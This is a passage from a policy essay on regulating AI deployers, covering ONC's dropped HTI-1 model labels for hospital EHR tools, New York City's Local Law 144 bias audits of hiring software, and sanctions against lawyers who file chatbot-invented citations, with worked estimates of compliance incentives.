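in each group, and more if each clinician judged several cases. It would also have to count how often clinicians rejected correct advice. A label that made them distrust everything would reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, much as the antidepressant warning reduced treatment without increasing monitoring.

### The developers' complaints

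Developers objected that the rule applied to certified EHR software but not to the many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals. The objection was fair, and the gap also weakened the rule, because a hospital put off by a labelled model's limits could buy an unlabelled one with worse limits. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat all such products alike. Since it could not require labels on all of them, it could treat them equally only by removing the labels.

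Some of the cost came from details of the rule that ONC could have changed without removing the labels. The rule required developers to support models that used any item from a federal list of standard health data, including items such as phone numbers, which are unlikely to help predict sepsis. HTI-5 proposed to shorten that list and remove the labels. A narrower rule might have cost less, though the developers' letter also questioned the value of the labels.

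Politics also influenced the decision to drop the labels. ONC cited two of President Biden's executive orders when it issued HTI-1, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. ONC gave compliance with that order as one reason for dropping the labels, but noted that it had first proposed the labels more than six months before Biden's order on AI safety.

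### Why a hospital needs its own test

A label can report only how a model performed somewhere else, and the same model can be much less useful in a different hospital. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of the patients who have sepsis and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Where 10% of patients have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 47%.

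In a hospital where only 2% have it, the share is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 14%.

The model is the same at both hospitals, and a label reporting the 80% and the 10% would be accurate at both. But six out of seven alerts at the second hospital would be false, and staff might well start ignoring them. In practice, the 80% and the 10% can also change, because hospitals treat different patients and record their data differently.

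Many hospitals do not run such tests. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analysed a 2023 national survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used predictive models built into their EHR, according to MedTech Dive. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of these had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. About 660 hospitals therefore used models without reporting a local accuracy test, and about 950 without reporting a bias test. The hospitals reported their own practices, so the figures are weak evidence of how thorough the tests were.

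Not all of these models affect treatment. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) mentions billing and appointment scheduling among their tasks. An error in a bill is easier to correct than a missed case of sepsis, so a hospital might reasonably test billing and scheduling models less. Bias in these models can still do harm, for instance if a scheduling model gives the least convenient appointments to patients who missed earlier ones because they lacked transport.

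### Which hospitals test

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or had built their own models instead of taking one from their EHR company. Hospitals that build models already employ people who know how to test them, and they have no supplier's assurances to rely on.

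Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all, so their patients avoided some untested predictions but also missed any benefit from good ones. Nong's team suggested that hospitals that skip testing may lack the money or skills, underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Under the compliance rule set out earlier, the cost of testing is then high, while the expected loss and the chance of a penalty look small.

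Small hospitals have a further difficulty that money alone won't solve, which is a shortage of patients. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the share of sepsis cases its model catches to within 10 percentage points, and the true figure is 80%. It needs about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62 cases of sepsis.

If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 3,100 admissions to estimate a sepsis model's accuracy. A hospital with 30,000 admissions a year has enough in five or six weeks, but one with 1,000 needs about three years. Testing for bias takes longer. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, an equally precise estimate takes the large hospital about a year and the small one about 31 years. This could be one reason why fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy.

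Small hospitals could pool their data or rely on results from a similar hospital. The external validation entry on an HTI-1 label was supposed to provide such results. The labels were therefore potentially most useful to hospitals that could not test models themselves, but those hospitals probably also had the fewest staff to read them.

### Do resources matter more than labels?

The 2023 survey supports the view that resources matter, but it can't show how much labels matter, because hospitals did not yet have them. The 2024 survey has the same limitation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* says that hospitals answered it between April and September, and the first labels appeared the following January. ONC found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. (ONC's 2023 figure is one percentage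 point higher than that of Nong's team, although both used the same survey.)

The same 2024 survey asked about generative AI, which produces text such as summaries of a patient's file. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% already used it within their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Such a tool is harder to test on local data than a sepsis alert. Staff can check an alert against whether the patient developed sepsis, but they have to read a summary against the file to find what it left out. As hospitals add these tools, the same small group of qualified staff has more to check.

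Later survey waves could separate the two explanations, because HTI-1 covered models supplied with certified EHRs but not those from other companies. If labels encouraged testing, hospitals should have increased testing of EHR companies' models more than of other models between 2024 and 2025. If testing rose equally for both, the cause was probably something else, such as bigger budgets or more concern about AI. Researchers would need to compare hospitals of similar size and wealth, since richer hospitals may buy more of their models from outside companies.

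The comparison would still miss an important use of labels, which is helping committees decide to reject a model. A committee that rejects a model after reading its label never tests it locally, so the label affects the decision without adding to the number of tests. A survey would have to ask about models that hospitals turned down or restricted as well as those they use.

### What changes on December 28

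ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification requirements, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed only 14 and revised seven. The labels belonged to one of the revised requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the rule drops the labels completely, along with the duty to manage the models' risks, which had included watching for drift, a decline in accuracy as patients or record-keeping change.

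According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's stated reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care and that the burden discouraged investment. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for all of HTI-5, so it can't be compared with the $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis models. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade group, did not mention the labels when it said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

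A large majority of those who commented on the labels wanted to keep them. Some argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers, since the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the labels to nutrition labels on food. The comparison partly supports keeping them, because a school's catering manager can use a food label even if the children never look at it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the government was weakening oversight when it should have been strengthening it.

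The appeal to the FDA leaves a gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many of the prediction tools inside EHRs fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. For those tools, the discrimination rule is the only remaining federal protection. It could help if a model treats one group of patients worse than another, but not if the model is equally inaccurate for everybody.

Some developers may keep publishing labels anyway. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to do so. Epic has already built the system for displaying them, so continuing is fairly cheap, but it can still stop. A smaller developer with an untested model has little reason to disclose that the model hasn't been tested.

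Yesil also expects hospitals to face more legal liability, but they could face less. A hospital that ignored a limit printed on the label would have been easy to blame because it had the information. Without the label, a hospital can say that the developer never disclosed the limit, though a patient's lawyer might answer that a careful hospital would have asked.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to require the developer to provide the 31 facts, and to provide them again whenever it updates the model. Unlike the federal rule, a contract could also let the hospital cancel if the model performed worse than promised. Large health systems have the bargaining power and lawyers to get such terms, but a small rural hospital probably couldn't get them unless it negotiated together with others.

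Labels also depend on what the developer knows before the hospital starts using the model. Medicare's trial of AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance shows what later checking can add. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit reveal that Medicare demanded corrections from four of its six AI suppliers in the first three months. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and after people had reviewed the rest the total came to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved

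(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 58%

of the requests that the software had not. This isn't necessarily an error rate, since software that is meant to pass doubtful cases to a person will pass on many good ones. But Medicare was paying the suppliers partly out of the savings from denials, so it had good reason to keep count. A hospital could do the same with its own models by recording which alerts staff overrode and what happened to those patients.

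## New York City's law on AI hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* binds the deployer directly, whereas the federal labels bound the companies that sold software to hospitals and left the hospitals free to ignore them. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year, though no regulator reviews it first. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

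The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. A few months later, researchers checked 391 employers and found audits for 18 of them. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law.

### The same tool can be inside or outside the law

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

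Two employers could buy the same program for scoring résumés and only one of them need an audit. The law would require an audit of an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not of one that weights all three equally. People outside the firms can't see the weights, and a recruiter who glances at the score before reading a résumé may not know how much the score affects the decision.

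### What the audit measures

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If 200 men apply and 100 advance, their selection rate is 50%. If 150 women apply and 57 advance, theirs is 38%, and their impact ratio is

0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

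The 0.76 is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. American regulators treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, however, so an employer could publish the 0.76 and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

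The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the auditors themselves say the audit is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool.

A good ratio may not even describe the employer that publishes it. The rule lets employers share an audit that pools their data, provided each has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers of equal size do this. Nine of them advance half of the men and half of the women, and the tenth advances half of the men but only a quarter of the women. The pooled rate for women is

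(9 × 50% + 25%) / 10 = 47.5%,

which gives a ratio of 0.95. All ten can publish that figure, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

### What the students found

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit or a notice to candidates.

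| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The 5% rate for audits may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample at random from a list of 511, to which they had added 14 employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search. A random draw would pick about 11 of those 14, which is more than half of the 18 audits. But the students also missed some documents. When the team emailed the employers, the 26 replies turned up two more audits. The students did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

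Public audits have remained scarce. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column applies the law to each.

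| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it uses the tool |
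| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rule says they must be conspicuous |

All seven look the same from outside, so the researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They call this "null compliance." Of the 26 firms that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were presumably right, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the claim.

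Some employers may have withheld their audits because the results were bad. In the published audits, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back bad results, and pooled data could also explain some of the high ratios. Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published audits omitted 20% of their ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

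### When silence is the cheaper choice

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. It could be higher if each applicant who received no notice counts as another violation, which they consider unclear. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reports that the city's own penalty schedule starts at $375.

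Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that expects the maximum fine if caught would save money by complying when the chance of being caught exceeds

20,000 / 547,500 ≈ 3.7%.

But a published ratio of 0.76 could help a rejected applicant sue. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software had rejected older applicants. If publication adds a 20% chance of a settlement that size, the expected cost of complying rises by $73,000, to $93,000. Complying would then be cheaper than ignoring the law only if the chance of being caught exceeded 17%. An employer that never commissions an audit also avoids learning something it might later have to disclose in court.

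The law did change what some employers do. One firm told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. Their response resembles that of the doctors who seem to have treated less depression when the FDA asked for more monitoring. Avoiding the tools may not have made hiring fairer, because the human recruiters who replaced the software don't have to publish impact ratios.

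### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

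Lost calls explain only part of the shortage. If both complaints came by phone and real callers fared no better than the testers, two complaints would imply about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of over eight million people. A bigger obstacle is that applicants rarely know there is anything to complain about. The department asks them for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, but an applicant who never received the required notice may not know that the employer used a tool at all. Complaints work better for problems that people can easily notice, such as an apartment without heat.

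The department reviewed 32 companies whose published audits researchers and civil liberties advocates had already located, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not show how many employers that had published nothing were breaking the law. The makers in the fentanyl program had likewise searched records that could not show the most serious violations.

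The department had few resources for the job. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach." But the department had not used its own workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

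In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But a system that relies on complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain would produce little evidence either way. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department agreed to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

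### What changed in 2026

Under a new mayor, the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

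All this could raise the chance of being caught. The narrow definition appears unchanged, since the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no new rule in August 2026. An investigator will still have to establish how much weight an employer gives to a score. That requires looking at past hiring decisions to see how far recruiters follow the software, because a demonstration shows only what it can do. If an employer claims to weigh three factors equally but almost never interviews anyone with a low score, the score is deciding who gets an interview.

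### The European duty to follow instructions

The EU's AI Act also puts duties directly on deployers, including employers that use AI to select applicants. Article 26 requires the deployer of a "high-risk" system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs that the deployer controls for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys.

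An employer has less room to avoid this law by redefining how it uses a tool. The developer normally makes the initial judgment about whether a hiring tool is high-risk, and must record its reasons if it decides the tool is not. It can't exempt a tool that profiles applicants, so reducing the weight of a score from 40% to a third would not remove such a tool from the law.

An inspector would need to compare an employer's settings and logs with the instructions to check whether the employer follows them. Suppose the instructions require a recruiter to review each rejection, and the log shows that one recruiter confirmed 400 in 20 minutes. That is three seconds each, too little time to read an application. The same log would not prove a violation if the instructions required human review only "as appropriate," as OpenAI's older contract did, so the regulator would have to review both the instructions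 and the deployer.

### Making silence checkable

Wright and colleagues would apply the New York law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to file their audits in one public place. The broader definition would cover some tools that barely affect decisions, and a small employer might have to pay for an audit it doesn't need. But coverage would then depend on what the software does, which an inspector can check much more easily than the employer's reasoning.

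A regulator that approved an AI model on the condition that nobody used it as "the main basis" for hiring would recreate New York's problem, because each deployer would decide for itself what its main basis was. A condition on any use that scores or ranks applicants would be easier to check. If the regulator wanted to exempt minor uses, it could require the deployer to file a short signed statement naming the model and explaining why the exemption applies. A deployer that used the model for hiring at all without filing a statement would then be in breach, and the regulator could use the developer's customer records to help identify which deployers to ask.

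Random inspections would supply the figure that the students could not. If 20% of silent employers were breaking the law, inspecting 100 chosen at random would estimate that share with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 8 percentage points.

The inspectors would need the power to demand records, but they would not need a single complaint.

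## Lawyers, chatbots and invented citations

If a general warning backed by liability is enough to change how any deployer behaves, it should be enough for lawyers. They have professional training, answer personally for what they sign, and can usually look up a case in minutes. Their mistakes are also easier to catch, because a judge and an opponent can check a filing for cases that a chatbot invented, while a job applicant has little way to find out that a New York employer skipped its bias audit.

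ChatGPT's warning reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin had nonetheless recorded 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material. Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, and the total doesn't measure how often lawyers ignore the warning.

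### From a $5,000 fine to a ban

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers filed a brief opposing the dismissal of an injury claim against an airline, and it cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fakes instead of correcting the record.

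Official warnings followed. The American Bar Association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024, and many courts issued standing orders on its use (Pfefferkorn, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court went further and required filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). California's bar and Texas have proposed similar rules.

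Penalties have also grown. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal magistrate judge who put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals set fines of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation, ComplexDiscovery reports. A federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in 2026, according to TrustCitation. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay opponents more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. In November 2026, the European human rights court banned a Romanian lawyer over AI use (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

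Some lawyers repeated the mistake even after someone had pointed it out. According to Scientific American, a lawyer sanctioned by the Alabama Supreme Court had promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, counsel filed many of them after learning of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. But such stories leave out lawyers who took the first warning seriously.

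### What the number of cases can show

Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* quotes Freund, who had publicly flagged dozens of these filings in 2025, as saying that penalties were not deterring anyone: "The proof is that it continues to happen." Such filings did increase steeply in 2025. The American figures below come from Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, and the worldwide figures come from Robert. Both used Charlotin's data.

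| Period | Known cases | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from July) | 9 | United States |
| 2024 | 34 | United States |
| 2025 (to October) | 299 | United States |
| 2026, first quarter | 462 | Worldwide |
| 2026, second quarter | 435 | Worldwide |
| 2026, third quarter | 376 | Worldwide |
| 2026, fourth quarter (to late November) | 117 | Worldwide |

But a rise in cases doesn't prove that warnings and fines had no effect. The number of known cases is roughly

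*N* = *A* × *h* × *u* × *d*.

Here *A* is the number of filings that people draft with AI, and *h* is the share of those drafts that contain an invented citation. Of these, *u* is the share that people file without catching the error, and *d* is the share that a judge notices and discusses in a decision. Warnings and fines mainly act on *u*. Suppose that *A* triples, *d* doubles, and *u* falls from 50% to 20%. The number of cases then changes by a factor of

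3 × 2 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 2.4.

Cases would more than double although people had become much more careful.

Use did grow quickly. The share of law-firm attorneys who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that AI-assisted drafting went from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in one California county in 2026. That estimate depends on detecting AI-assisted text, which is difficult, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. People probably also got better at finding fake citations, since Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and lawyers now use keyword alerts to find new examples.

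The decline in 2026 calls for the same caution, because the latest totals may still grow as more decisions reach the database. The rate at which Charlotin adds cases is a useful check. The database held 1,455 cases on May 17 and, according to Vaquill AI, 2,184 on October 10, an increase of about 5.0 a day. From then until Robert's article on November 23, it grew by about 3.4 a day. The slowdown therefore looks real, unless Charlotin was spending less time on the search.

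Charlotin largely credits better AI models, which would mean that *h* fell while *u* may not have changed. The best measurements of *h* end too early to confirm this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were fake with early models, 1.23% with the best model of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. So the fake rate had fallen steeply before most of the known cases occurred, then rose part of the way back. Developers have since released several newer models.

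### Did lawyers become more careful than other people?

People who represent themselves in court are a rough comparison group for lawyers. They use the same chatbots but have no law license to lose, and courts have found that many don't know a chatbot can invent a case. If professional discipline were working, lawyers' share of the filings with invented citations should have fallen.

It barely moved. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 114 American cases involving lawyers or their staff and 160 involving people without a lawyer, so lawyers accounted for 42%. By June 2026 there were 1,058 American cases, and UNC Law Library puts the lawyers' share at about 40%. Lawyers' share of the cases added in between was therefore roughly

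(0.40 × 1,058 − 114) / (1,058 − 274) ≈ 39%.

Lawyers' steady share of invented-citation cases is weak evidence that tougher sanctions did little, because courts can also penalize people without lawyers, and the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that AI drafting is more common among people who represent themselves. If their use also grew faster, lawyers' share would have fallen even if lawyers had taken no extra care, so the steady share is more discouraging.

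A rate would be more useful than a share, but no good estimate exists. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, divides 955 documented American cases by about 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio warns that many fakes go unnoticed and that most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI. The data don't rule out a much higher rate among AI users. For example, under the hypothetical assumptions that courts documented only one fake in 100 and that only one case in ten involved AI drafting, the rate among AI users would be 1,000 times higher, or about 2.4%.

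Surveys suggest that lawyers already believe the warning. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 250 legal professionals in which 67% had corrected or overridden AI output and 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. The corrections suggest that many lawyers do some checking, but the survey doesn't show whether they check every citation.

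### Why a lawyer might still skip the check

Lawyers whom courts have caught often blame a lack of time. Suppose a brief has ten citations, and checking each takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $250 in total. With GPT-5.1's rate of fakes, and treating each citation as independent, the chance that at least one is fake is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 49%.

With the best model of mid-2024 it is about 12%. If the only cost of a fake were a $5,000 sanction, checking would pay when the chance of being caught exceeded

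250 / (0.49 × 5,000) ≈ 10%

with GPT-5.1, but about 42% with the more accurate model. Better models therefore reduce the number of fakes and also the reason to look for them. Larger penalties can offset this. At $55,000, checking pays even with the more accurate model once the chance of being caught exceeds about 4%. Damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would lower these thresholds further.

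Some lawyers also misunderstand what their software does. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that eight filings contained nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI thought it was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and was checking the citations itself. A warning that answers may be wrong would not correct that belief, but a warning that the tool does not check whether cases exist might. A database connection does not guarantee accurate answers either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

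### Experiments on chatbot warnings

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's actual warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three deliberately ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and was allowed to switch. Half the students, chosen at random, saw the warning displayed prominently.

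The students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce its influence. The students gave its advice about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier experiments.

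Unlike the students, who had committed to an answer before ChatGPT disagreed with them, a lawyer who asks for supporting cases has no earlier answer to defend and wants the result to be right. The trial's ambiguous cases also had no clearly correct diagnosis, so it measured how far students followed advice, not whether they caught errors. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective, but it relied on self-ratings from 52 people and did not record whether they had read the disclaimer.

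More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relationships described in the answer made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Both the relationship markings and a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

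Links to sources worked better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, though people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The benefit of sources makes sense for legal research, where "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every citation and so doesn't help a lawyer decide which one to check. A link to the decision makes each check quicker, and a missing link is a reason for suspicion. But a link helps only if the lawyer reads the decision, because a genuine case may not support the argument.

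### The firm as deployer

A law firm could have someone other than whoever wrote the brief check it, which a lawyer working alone can't do. Pfefferkorn's data fit the idea that this matters. Of the 129 firms and government offices in the cases involving lawyers, half were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000. But most American law practices are small, which partly explains the 90% share.

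The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals. In it, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said their firm enforced a written policy. More than half said their firm offered no training on responsible AI use and planned none.

A policy may also protect the firm without preventing the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who filed invented quotations attributed to real cases. After learning of the mistake, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. That may be fair to a firm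 that had made an effort, but it gives other firms more reason to write policies and train staff than to pay a second person to read filings.

There is little evidence on what firms change after a sanction. White & Case (2026) sensibly advises firms to verify AI work, set guidelines and train staff regularly, but doesn't show that this reduces errors. After two incidents at Gordon Rees, a large American firm, opponents accused it of a third in February 2026, according to The Criterion AI. The court had not ruled when that account appeared. Firms could test a new policy by having someone recheck a random sample of briefs before filing and comparing how many contained a false citation before and after the policy began.

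### Checking at the point of filing

Florida's rule makes the filer vouch for the citations. As with the signed agreement in the fentanyl program, the signature doesn't prove that anyone did the work. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal to make filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Filers would then at least have to look for the decisions, but the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies that ChatGPT had made up.

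A court's electronic filing system could instead look up each citation and hold back a brief when one doesn't match a real case. Free databases already let anyone check citations against court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). This check would work for both lawyers and people representing themselves.

A system for checking citations should stay simple, though. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on legal excerpts that included deliberate errors. The best found 84.4% of the errors and reliably spotted nonexistent cases. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%, which implies that about 41% of its alarms were correct. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, an even larger share of alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged brief could make people miss deadlines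 over genuine citations. It would be better to block a brief only when a citation matches no known case, and to let the filer release it by attaching a copy of the case from an identifiable source.

Looking up the citations would not have caught the Delaware lawyer's mistake, because the cases were real. Such errors seem to be becoming more important. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court said in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Software can check a quotation against the decision, but somebody still has to read the case to catch a misstated ruling.

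## The restricted frontier model releases of 2026

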